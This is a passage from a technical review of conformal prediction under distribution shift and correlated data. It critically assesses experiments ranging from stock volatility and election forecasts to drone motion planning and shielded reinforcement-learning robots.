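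The true weights restored average coverage, but coverage then varied more from trial to trial. The researchers traced this to the smaller effective sample size. When they ran the ordinary conformal method on unshifted test points with only that many calibration scores, coverage varied by nearly the same amount.

The weighted intervals were also longer than those from this reduced calibration set. Tibshirani and colleagues attributed this to the linear model, which they fitted to unshifted data and did not adjust. Weights can correct the radius for a new distribution, but they can't make the model more accurate there. Similarly, a dynamics model trained on slow driving would have valid but wide weighted bounds for fast driving.

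The results with estimated weights look as good as those with the true ones, but the test was easy for logistic regression, which assumes that the logarithm of the ratio is linear in the inputs. Here it is exactly linear. The random forest makes no such assumption, but in about 2% of cases it gave a probability of 1 that a point came from the shifted set. That implies an infinite weight, so the researchers kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. Even within those limits, one point can weigh 9,801 times as much as another, which may be why the random-forest intervals varied more in length and were sometimes much longer than those from logistic regression.

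Their figures show the median interval length in each trial, which stays finite even if nearly half of the intervals are infinite. The median is therefore a poor measure of how often a weighted method returns an infinite interval. An engineer would want to see the share of infinite intervals separately.

On unshifted test points, weights learned by logistic regression gave nearly the same coverage and interval lengths as the unweighted method, and those learned by a random forest gave only slightly more variable results.

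The experiment confirms the theorem on independent data with a moderate shift in two of five inputs. It does not test the two difficulties of a dynamical system, correlated data and a changed policy. Random splitting removes any correlation between neighbouring measurements, and the classifier used inputs from the shifted distribution, which are unavailable until a new policy has been run.

### Policies that diverge over 20 and 40 steps

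Foffano and colleagues varied the size of the shift and the length of the run. They simulated a shop that holds up to ten items and decides each day how many to order. It sells items for 4 each and pays 2 for each item it buys, 2 for each item it stores, and a fixed charge for every order. They used two versions of the shop, one with average demand of ten items a day and a fixed charge of 1, and one with average demand of six and a fixed charge of 3.

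The behaviour policy orders a random quantity 40% of the time and otherwise follows the best policy. The target policy does the same, but its share of random orders is set between 15% and 65%. The two policies are identical at 40% and differ more as the share moves away from it. The task is to predict the target policy's total profit over 20 or 40 days, with 90% coverage, from runs of the behaviour policy.

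At either extreme, the mean square of a run's likelihood ratio grows by a factor of 1.22 per day, reaching 56 after 20 days and about 3,200 after 40. If runs were weighted by these raw ratios, 3,200 logged runs of 40 days would be about as informative as one run of the target policy. Foffano and colleagues use averaged weights, which reduce this loss.

The study compares three conformal intervals with a baseline that has no coverage guarantee. The baseline takes the logged runs that began with the same stock as the new run and weights their profits by the estimated ratios. It then computes the 5% and 95% quantiles and smooths them by resampling. It puts no weight at infinity for the new run. Each comparison averages 30 repetitions, each with 2,000 test starting states.

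At 20 days, the conformal interval with a symmetric score kept 90% coverage for every target policy, but it did so by widening around a fixed centre, so it became long when the policies differed a lot. The two versions with separate quantiles for the lower and upper ends gave intervals that shifted with the target policy's profits, and these were shorter and had better coverage. The baseline gave similar intervals while the policies were close. As the policies diverged, its intervals became too short and off-centre, and its coverage fell. At 40 days its coverage fell much more steeply, and it reached 90% only when the two policies were almost the same. All three conformal methods had better coverage than the baseline.

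The baseline's failure is expected when a few runs carry most of the weight, because its quantiles then come from a handful of profits that seldom span the true range. Foffano and colleagues note that a conformal version of the baseline would have made the comparison fairer.

The exact guarantee did not apply to these experiments because the weights were estimates, but the results suggest that the estimates were good enough. The estimator was a simple average over training runs that shared a starting stock and a profit, which works because both take a limited number of values. The researchers left out their two other estimators because simulating enough runs from a learned model took too much computation and the neural network had trouble with dissimilar policies. A robot's position is continuous, so no two of its runs share a starting state exactly, and an engineer would need something like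 the neural network.

### Noise with a memory of known length

Correlation alone harms coverage much less than a change of policy does, at least in the simulation Barber and Pananjady use to introduce their theorem. Each noise value is the sum of the latest t + 1 independent draws from a normal distribution. Neighbouring values share most of their terms, while values more than t steps apart share none and are independent. The prediction model is the true function, so each score is the size of the noise. The researchers calibrated on n consecutive steps and checked whether the 90% interval covered the next one. They repeated this a million times for each setting, which leaves a random error of about 0.03 percentage points.

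Coverage was 90% when t was zero, as the standard theorem requires. With longer memories it fell below 90%, by an amount that looked proportional to t/n. The theorem allows a loss of this form. Dependence vanishes at a gap of t steps, so the mixing coefficient there is zero and the bound reduces to t/(n + 1). For t = 10 and n = 1,000, that is about one percentage point. The older bound, of order √(t/n), would allow about ten. It would also predict that quadrupling the data halves the loss, but in the simulation the loss fell to about a quarter.

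A stationary sequence still loses some coverage because the new score always comes last. In a list of n + 1 scores, 90% lie at or below the list's own 90% quantile, so coverage averaged over all positions is right. When a score in the middle is large, its neighbours on both sides tend to be large too, which raises the quantile. The last score has neighbours on only one side, so when it is large the quantile rises less, and the score is more likely to exceed it.

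For the simulated process, if t is much smaller than n and the target is 90%, coverage falls below the target by roughly 0.1 × t/n. With t = 10 and n = 1,000, coverage is about 89.9%, compared with a guarantee of 89%. An engineer with enough data for the bound to be useful will probably lose almost no coverage in practice.

This holds only when the calibration sequence is long compared with the time over which its data stay correlated. The sequence was too short for the robot that calibrated on a single stretch of floor.

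Oliveira and colleagues tested plain split conformal prediction on real and synthetic dependent data. They conclude that dependence had a relatively small effect on coverage, smaller than their theory allows. They used the 1 − α quantile of the calibration scores without the usual small upward correction, because they see no obvious correction that would give dependent data the same guarantee that the usual one gives independent data.

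### What online corrections cost on stable data

Gui and colleagues tested the drawbacks of a long-run guarantee on independent data, where no correction is necessary. They varied the exponent r in the limit κ × T^(−r), where a larger r means stricter control of the miss rate. The simulated outcome follows a sine curve plus noise that grows with the input. After scaling by the noise level, the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, so the ideal threshold for 90% coverage is 0.9. Each experiment has 500 runs of 250,000 steps.

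The first experiments used truncated split conformal prediction. With κ = 0.5, every run stayed within the limits throughout. At r = 0.3, truncation was almost never needed, and the method behaved like ordinary split conformal prediction. The expected number of steps on which truncation changed the outcome grew roughly as √T at r = 0.5 and as T^0.7 at r = 0.7, in line with the theory.

In a second comparison, truncation and adaptive conformal inference (ACI) had the same guarantee, with κ = 2. ACI started at the ideal threshold of 0.9, which a user would not know, and its step sizes shrank over time. Even so, it accumulated disagreements with the ideal predictor faster than truncation did at all three values of r.

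The theorems concern growth rates, but the size of the difference also matters, and it can be estimated because the scores are uniform. At r = 0.5, ACI should disagree with the ideal predictor on about 2,500 of the 250,000 steps, or 1%. Split conformal prediction should disagree on about 240, and truncation would hardly ever affect it at this setting. At r = 0.7, ACI's share rises to about 3%. These disagreement rates are small for an engineer worried that a policy change could halve coverage.

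One of their plots makes constant-step ACI look worse than it would in normal use, because the step is 1, the entire range of the scores. A miss at the threshold of 0.9 raises it to 1.8, and the next nine sets contain every outcome. On real data, Gibbs and Candès ran ACI with a step of γ = 0.005 on its level. On stable data with accurate quantiles, the miss probability of that version would typically stay within about 1.5 percentage points of 10%.

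### Stock volatility

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on daily stock prices, whose distribution changes without warning. Each day they predicted the square of the stock's return, a measure of volatility, using a standard financial model called GARCH that they refitted daily to the last 1,250 trading days. Each score was the prediction error divided by the predicted volatility. They compared ACI with an otherwise identical method that kept its level fixed at 0.1, and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days, about two years.

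They examined 12 stocks and plotted four, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them. One was Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company. The fixed method failed to cover its volatility during the 2008 financial crisis, when most of the scores in the method's window still came from calm years. ACI's coverage on the four stocks never moved further from 90% than chance variation would produce if each prediction had an independent 10% chance of a miss. ACI also performed well on the other eight stocks. The selection therefore exaggerates how often the fixed method fails, but it probably does not make ACI look better than it is.

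ACI's good result in this test is less informative than it looks, because the update almost guarantees it. The number of excess misses in any window equals the drop in the level divided by γ, so over 500 days with γ = 0.005, a change of 0.1 in the level moves coverage by only 4 percentage points. For coverage to fall to 80%, the level would have to drop by 0.25 within the window. Since it cannot fall below −0.0045, it would have to start above 0.245. ACI normally works at levels near 0.1, so a collapse in two-year coverage was nearly impossible whatever the stocks did. If misses were independent and occurred at the target rate, coverage would typically deviate by 1.3 percentage points. Staying within twice that range means the level changed by less than about 0.07.

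An infinite interval always counts as covering the true value. The main text of the study compares only coverage, so it does not show whether ACI's intervals stayed narrow enough to use during the crisis. A robot could not plan a path with intervals that were too wide.

### Scaling the errors first

On the same data, ACI's two-year coverage swung much more widely around 90% when Gibbs and Candès stopped dividing the error by the predicted volatility. A larger step size only partly reduced the swings. The unscaled errors grow and shrink with the market, so the right level keeps changing and ACI has to keep adjusting to it. Scaled errors have a more stable distribution, so ACI has to adjust less.

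An engineer can try rescaling the errors before choosing any repair. Suppose the warehouse robot's prediction errors have the same distribution at high speed as at low speed, except that they are three times as large. Dividing the high-speed errors by three gives scores with the same distribution at both speeds, so switching from a slow policy to a fast one would not change the marginal distribution of the scores. If the calibration transitions were also independent, the ordinary method would keep its 90% coverage after the switch, with prediction sets three times as wide for fast transitions as for slow ones. In practice the engineer has to estimate the factor from logged data, and can only do so for speeds at which the robot has driven.

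Gibbs and Candès also tried updating the level from a weighted average of recent misses, with weights that shrink by 5% for each step back in time, instead of from the latest miss alone. The level followed a smoother but otherwise almost identical path.

### Election results by time zone

Their other test falls between a simulated shift and a recorded sequence. They predicted the votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 American counties in 2020 from each county's population by age, sex, ethnicity, income and education. The method follows one that *The Washington Post* used on election night. A model predicts a low and a high quantile of the vote, and the conformal step then adjusts both.

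The researchers used real votes but chose the order in which they arrived. They sorted the counties by time zone, from the eastern states to Hawaii, and shuffled them within each zone. This imitates the way results come in from east to west, and it creates sudden shifts at the boundaries between zones. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to a robot switching policy.

The fixed-level method's coverage over 300 consecutive counties dropped well below 90% at the changes of time zone. ACI stayed close to 90% throughout, with deviations like those of coin flips. The ACI update constrains coverage less tightly in this test than in the stock test because the window is shorter. With 300 counties, a change of 0.1 in the level moves coverage by almost 7 percentage points.

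In this setup, ACI receives each county's result before predicting the next, whereas on a real election night results arrive in batches and feedback is delayed.

### What a log cannot test

The real-data results of Oliveira and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Gibbs and Candès on whether plain split conformal prediction works on time series, probably because the two studies test different assumptions. It works well on correlated data as long as the process stays the same and the calibration data are long enough. It fails when the process changes, as it did for Fannie Mae.

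None of these studies runs the ordinary, weighted and adaptive methods on the same recorded data from a physical system, so they provide no ranking of the three. The experiments also use different measures of success. The aerofoil study uses coverage under a known shift, the shop simulation uses coverage and interval length, and the stock test uses coverage over time.

Weighting is particularly hard to check on a recorded sequence. Checking whether weighted bounds cover the errors of a new policy requires data from that policy, which could instead be used to calibrate directly. The resampling method from the aerofoil study partly solves this problem if the behaviour policy was random and the log includes its action probabilities. The engineer sets aside some logged runs and keeps each with a probability proportional to its likelihood ratio. The remaining runs have exactly the same distribution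 as runs of the target policy, including real physics and sensor noise, and the engineer can count how many of them the weighted bound covers.

The share of runs kept depends on how much the policies differ. For the robot whose new policy differs from the old one only at three junctions, the largest weight is 1.8³, or about 5.8, and about 17% of the runs are kept. If the policies differ in the same way at all 20 steps, about one run in 127,000 is kept.

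Recorded sequences can't test what happens when a controller uses the bound, because the bound can't change the recorded data. The prediction intervals did not affect Fannie Mae's share price or the county votes. Likewise, if an engineer replays a robot's log and computes ACI's radius at each step, the radius does not change the robot's recorded path. The replay therefore can't show how often a controller that used the radius would have stopped, or where the robot would have been when the misses occurred.

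## Closed-loop experiments with robots and simulated controllers

In a closed-loop experiment, the controller uses the prediction set to choose its next action, so the set can change what happens next. Researchers can count how often the sets leave the robot without a safe action, and how often a miss, where the true outcome falls outside the set, ends in a collision. Coverage alone does not determine either number, because a miss does no harm if the error points away from the robot, and a robot with no safe action left can crash even when every set contains the true outcome.

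In most of these experiments, a robot plans its motion among moving obstacles. The planner uses the robot's exact dynamics, and the researchers calibrate a model that predicts the obstacles' positions. The methods stay the same because the score is still the distance between a predicted and a true position.

### A drone that dodges a frisbee

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, combined adaptive conformal inference (ACI) with model predictive control, in which a planner works out the next several actions, executes only the first and then plans again. In their simulation, a drone plans ten steps ahead, 20 times a second, while a frisbee flies towards it. A linear model fitted to recent observations predicts the frisbee's position at each step. Each prediction horizon has its own ACI level and radius, and the radius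 sets how far the planned path must stay from the predicted position. The method updates each level using the newest forecast whose outcome is known.

Their goal was a collision probability of at most α at every time step, but the theorem is weaker. It bounds the average over T steps of the probability of no collision, which is at least

1 − α − (α + γ)/(γT)

if the level starts at α. It uses only the one-step forecasts, because the planner replans before the later ones matter. Suppose a throw lasts three seconds, or 60 steps. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, the last term is 0.18, so the bound on the average is only 77%. As many as 14 of the 60 sets could miss, and all of them could miss while the frisbee is next to the drone.

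Dixit and colleagues also change ACI in a way that the proof does not cover. They cap the radius at the largest error physically possible in one step, which is harmless if that limit is right. But they also reset the level to 0 whenever it would become negative, which cancels part of the correction after a miss. Their simulations used the last 30 measurements of the obstacle. If these supply 30 scores, the radius falls below the cap only when the level is at least 1/31, or 3.2%. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.13, the largest of their ten step sizes, ten hits raise the level from 0 to 0.0325. The eleventh set can then miss, which returns the level to 0. This cycle can repeat forever, with a miss rate of 9% instead of 2.5%. Their method averages over all ten step sizes, so this extreme case is unlikely, but the guarantee no longer holds for every sequence.

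ACI can also be too cautious. In a separate test without a controller, ACI built prediction sets for the motion of a chaotic double pendulum with a target miss rate of 10%. The one-step sets missed only 0.9% to 2.4% of the time, depending on the coordinate. Sets this wide would leave a planner less room to move.

The drone experiment included 1,000 simulations for each target and compared ACI with two other ways of estimating uncertainty. One used the bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how much the predictions vary. The other used a Kalman filter, which treats the errors as Gaussian.

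| Target miss rate | Method | Planner feasible | No collision, among feasible runs | Average smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | ACI | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.91 |
| 2.5% | Bootstrap | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
| 2.5% | Kalman filter | 97.1% | 100% | 5.27 |
| 5% | ACI | 80.9% | 100% | 2.74 |
| 5% | Bootstrap | 90.3% | 100% | 4.97 |
| 5% | Kalman filter | 97.6% | 100% | 4.25 |

Dixit and colleagues emphasise that the drone passed closer to the frisbee with ACI, which shows that the method was less conservative. However, the collision figures exclude every run in which the planner became infeasible, meaning that no path satisfied all its constraints. At the 2.5% target, 831 of the 1,000 ACI runs were feasible and collision-free, compared with 874 for the bootstrap and 971 for the Kalman filter. The theorem assumes a feasible planner, so it gives no guarantee for the infeasible runs. Dixit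 and colleagues attribute these runs to sudden changes in the radius when the step size is too large, and suggest adding a backup controller.

All seven ACI collisions occurred at the stricter target, 2.5%. If both targets had the same collision rate, the chance of this would be less than 1%. The cause is unclear. Thirty scores may be too few for a 2.5% target, which would make the radius jump between the cap and a much smaller value. However, the planner was feasible slightly more often at 2.5% than at 5%.

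The simulated drone also followed the linear equations that the planner used, and the frisbee did not react to the drone. The radius therefore changed the drone's path but not the errors that the radius had to cover. The experiment tests a planner that depends on ACI, but not the feedback loop in which a controller's caution changes the model's errors.

### Trading confidence for a path

A planner that finds no feasible path could accept less confidence. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) build this option into the search in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*. Before the robot moves, their global planner assigns a confidence to each location and time, using past runs with recorded obstacle paths. This confidence is the share of those runs in which the largest prediction error at that time was smaller than the location's distance from the nearest predicted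 obstacle. The planner then searches over locations, times and confidence levels, and discards anything below a minimum confidence.

By the union bound, the probability of a collision during the run is at most the sum of 1 − c over all time steps, where c is the confidence at each step. One version of the search minimizes total travel time plus a multiple of the sum of −log c over the moves. For c close to 1, −log c is almost equal to 1 − c, so the search in effect trades off travel time against the bound on collision risk. For example, a path with 50 steps at 99.9% confidence has a risk bound of 5%. The planner can still add one step through a crowded gap at 90%, but this raises the bound to 15%.

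The stated probabilities are somewhat too high, however, because the confidence formula leaves out the usual n + 1 correction. Suppose there are 99 calibration runs and the path stays farther from the obstacles than the largest error at each of 50 steps. The formula then gives 100% confidence for each step and for the whole run. The rank proof supports only 99% per step, which gives 50% for the run under the union bound.

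The planner also chooses its confidence levels using the calibration errors, so it tends to favor places and times where those errors happened to be small. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage at a level the user fixes in advance. The theorem assumes that this guarantee also holds at each level the planner chooses.

Liang and colleagues also present a local planner that needs no calibration set and uses ACI to adjust its margins as the robot moves. Like the drone's planner, it controls only the long-run miss rate because it relies on ACI. They tested their methods in numerical experiments.

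### A shield for a robot with hidden mass and friction

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) calibrate a learned model of the robot's motion. Gravity and the robot's mass, inertia, damping and friction change between episodes, and the robot does not observe their values. The model is a weighted sum of neural networks trained beforehand on 1,000 episodes. During an episode, the robot refits only the weights of the sum to its recent transitions, so the model adapts without retraining.

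A shield is a program that checks a learned policy's actions and replaces the unsafe ones. When the robot is near an obstacle, this shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each. It then subtracts two ACI radii from the predicted clearance, one for the error in the robot's position and one for the error in the obstacle's. It picks at random among the best actions with positive clearance. If there are none, it takes the action with the most clearance.

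Choosing among predictions in this way favours actions whose danger the model underestimates. Scores from an earlier policy would not reflect this effect, but ACI accounts for it because its feedback comes from the actions the robot takes.

### From a long-run frequency to a probability at each step

The theorem of Kwon and colleagues bounds the long-run share of unsafe steps by α + ε(1 − α), where ε is the long-run share of steps at which no action passes the check. The proof requires that, at each step, the prediction error stays within the radius with probability at least 1 − α. Kwon and colleagues assume this in the main text but treat it as a consequence of ACI in the appendix.

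ACI does not guarantee a coverage probability at each step, because its long-run guarantee allows misses to cluster. Kwon and colleagues note that the hidden parameters stay constant within an episode and that the calibration data come from that same episode. But they acknowledge that the distribution of states and actions changes as the robot moves, so these conditions do not guarantee per-step coverage either.

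A simple count recovers almost the same bound without that assumption. If a step is unsafe, either no action passed the check or the prediction error was larger than the radius. In every run, therefore,

unsafe steps ≤ steps with no passing action + misses

In the long run, ACI keeps the misses to a fraction α of the steps for any sequence, so the share of unsafe steps is at most α + ε. With α = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 12% instead of 11.8%. When ACI returns a set with infinite radius, no action can pass, so the step counts towards ε.

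The count doesn't give the probability of a miss at any particular moment, though, and a shield depends on when misses happen. In the experiments, the robot was close enough to an obstacle to trigger the full check on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the robot and the task. If ACI misses on 2% of all steps and every miss falls on a step with a full check, the margin would fail on more than a quarter of the checks in the task with the fewest checks. The shield also has no ACI margin during the first 100 steps of each episode, while it collects calibration data.

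### How often the shielded robots broke the rules

Kwon and colleagues set α to 2% and tested two simulated robots, a point robot and a car, on four tasks each. They trained three policies per method, with different random seeds, and ran each for 100 test episodes. They measured reward, the share of steps with a violation, running time and how often the shield ran its full check, but not the coverage of the prediction sets.

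The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation, averaged over the three seeds. RCPO and PPO-Lag are standard algorithms that penalise violations during training. The full method adds the shield and an extra training penalty for dangerous actions. Its ranges cover four settings, from 5 to 50, for the number of actions the shield samples.

| Robot and task | RCPO alone | RCPO with full method | PPO-Lag alone | PPO-Lag with full method |
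|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reach a goal | 2.50 | 1.96–2.34 | 3.35 | 2.60–2.86 |
| Point, press a button | 1.69 | 1.58–2.43 | 2.94 | 2.67–3.12 |
| Point, push an object | 0.63 | 0.51–0.90 | 1.15 | 0.82–1.27 |
| Point, drive in a circle | 2.47 | 1.38–2.16 | 13.38 | 2.03–4.25 |
| Car, reach a goal | 2.23 | 1.84–2.65 | 3.36 | 3.43–3.79 |
| Car, press a button | 1.89 | 1.52–1.99 | 3.58 | 2.64–3.35 |
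| Car, push an object | 0.60 | 0.50–0.86 | 1.14 | 1.01–1.48 |
| Car, drive in a circle | 1.58 | 1.28–1.88 | 2.57 | 0.93–1.49 |

The violation rate was above 2% in 29 of the 64 combinations of task, base algorithm and setting. This is consistent with the theorem, because ε can be as large as the share of steps with a full check. So α does not limit the violation rate in practice, though an engineer might think it does. At a rate of 2%, a robot would be in violation for an average of 20 steps in a 1,000-step episode.

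The benefit of the method varied widely. With PPO-Lag, it greatly reduced violations for the point robot driving in a circle, but the car trying to reach a goal did worse at every setting. With RCPO, the violation rate was lower than the baseline's in 19 of 32 cases. The baselines had an advantage because they received the true hidden parameters. Sampling more actions had no consistent effect, which Kwon and colleagues attribute mainly to large prediction errors.

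Further tests added obstacles and used hidden parameters outside the training range. In these tests, the full method balanced reward and violations better than the other algorithms. It increased running time by 5% to 45%, depending on the task.

### When coverage fails and the robot does not crash

Rahaman and colleagues measured both coverage and safety in a crowd simulator called ORCA. A vehicle drives along a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, one coming towards it in its own lane. They created ten environments, with the obstacles' destinations steadily further to the side from one environment to the next. They trained a generative model of the prediction errors on five environments and kept the other five for testing. Four of the test environments lie between two training environments, so this is mostly a test of interpolation.

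The vehicle first observes the obstacles briefly to measure their average sideways speed. The generative model takes that speed as input and produces synthetic prediction errors, which set the radius. The synthetic errors were closest to the real ones when the model received the correct speed for the environment, so the model had learned how speed affects the errors.

They compared four radii, all with a target of 90% for the whole run. The first came from calibration data for a single fixed environment, and the second from synthetic errors alone. The other two added a safety allowance for the difference between synthetic and real errors, estimated from test data in one case and derived from a formula in the other. They tested each radius with a planner that fixed its whole path at the start and with one that replanned at every step.

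Without replanning, the vehicle with the fixed calibration data often collided, and the one with synthetic errors alone also collided. Replanning reduced collisions even where coverage got worse. The two radii with an allowance kept coverage at the 90% target and gave near-perfect safety in all ten environments.

Coverage and safety differ partly because the paper counts a run as covered only if every forecast, for every obstacle, horizon and planning time, falls within its radius. One poor long-range forecast makes the run a miss, even though a planner that replans will have corrected it before the vehicle arrives. Collisions happened only when an obstacle ended up far outside its predicted region.

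The same gap appeared in the maze simulation from *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, where every run stayed safe despite low coverage. The safety margin assumes that every error pushes the robot in the most dangerous direction, but most errors don't. The counterexample in the same paper shows that engineers can't rely on this extra margin.

Rahaman and colleagues use the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the largest amount by which any error has to move to turn one distribution into the other. But their formula for the allowance bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance, a root-mean-square version, and this doesn't limit the ∞-Wasserstein distance. If 99% of the synthetic errors are exact and 1% are too small by a metre, the 2-Wasserstein distance is 10 cm but the ∞-Wasserstein distance is a metre. The difference hardly matters for 90% coverage, but it could for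 99.9%.

Speed may also be an obstacle. Planning alone takes about 42 milliseconds per step, and the total with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples stays below half a second. Rahaman and colleagues consider this feasible for real-time use, but the simulated vehicle moves in steps of an eighth of a second, so a planner that took close to half a second would fall behind.

### Fixed plans for an environment that reacts

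Rahaman and colleagues leave obstacles that respond to the vehicle for future work. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address such obstacles, but their planner fixes the whole sequence of commands before each episode, and the vehicle executes it however the pedestrian behaves. This makes the theory easier, because the difference between two policies is then the difference between two lists of commands. It also removes the feedback that prevented collisions in the corridor.

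In tests on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter, the planner's safety guarantee reportedly held and its margin converged. An earlier iterative method guaranteed safety only once the margin had converged, which might never happen.

In the barrier-function experiments, the controller responds to the current state, but the pendulum simulation tested only the easier case, in which the margin starts too large and shrinks. A margin that starts too small is a harder test for a method meant to keep every episode safe, because the system runs with too little protection while the margin grows.

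### What these run counts can reveal

All five of these planning and shielding studies used simulations, which Kwon and colleagues name as a limitation of their work. The frisbee study has enough runs per setting to detect failure rates below 1%, but only among runs with a feasible planner. At the 5% target, none of the 809 feasible runs ended in a collision, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate is 0.37%. At the 2.5% target, seven of the 838 feasible runs did, and the limit is about 1.6%. Counting every infeasible run as a collision would raise the failure rates to about 19% and 17%.

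The shielding study ran 100 test episodes per trained policy. Even if a policy had completed all 100 without a violation, this would rule out only failure rates above 3%. Pooling the three policies trained with different seeds gives 300 episodes, which would lower the limit to 1% if none had a violation. However, that limit would apply to a policy drawn at random from the three, not to the specific one an engineer would deploy.

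Rahaman and colleagues present their safety results as a chart, and the main text does not state the number of runs. A bar at 100% would be consistent with a failure rate of 3% if it represented 100 runs, or 0.3% if it represented 1,000. Either number of runs would be enough to check a 90% target but not to support a claim of 99.9% safety, which requires 2,995 runs without a failure. With 100 steps per run and half a second of computation per step, those runs would take about 42 hours per environment on one computer. They are easy to divide among many machines, so simulated experiments could include far more runs.

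On hardware, each run takes a person's time and can damage the robot. Certifying 99% safety would take 299 real frisbee throws without a failure, and certifying 20 versions of the planner would take almost 6,000. Physical trials would also test errors that these simulations leave out. The drone would not follow the planner's equations exactly, and ACI would have to learn from measured positions. If the tracking system is off by 5 cm, the prediction sets would still cover the measured position at the target rate, but the true position could be up to 5 cm outside them.
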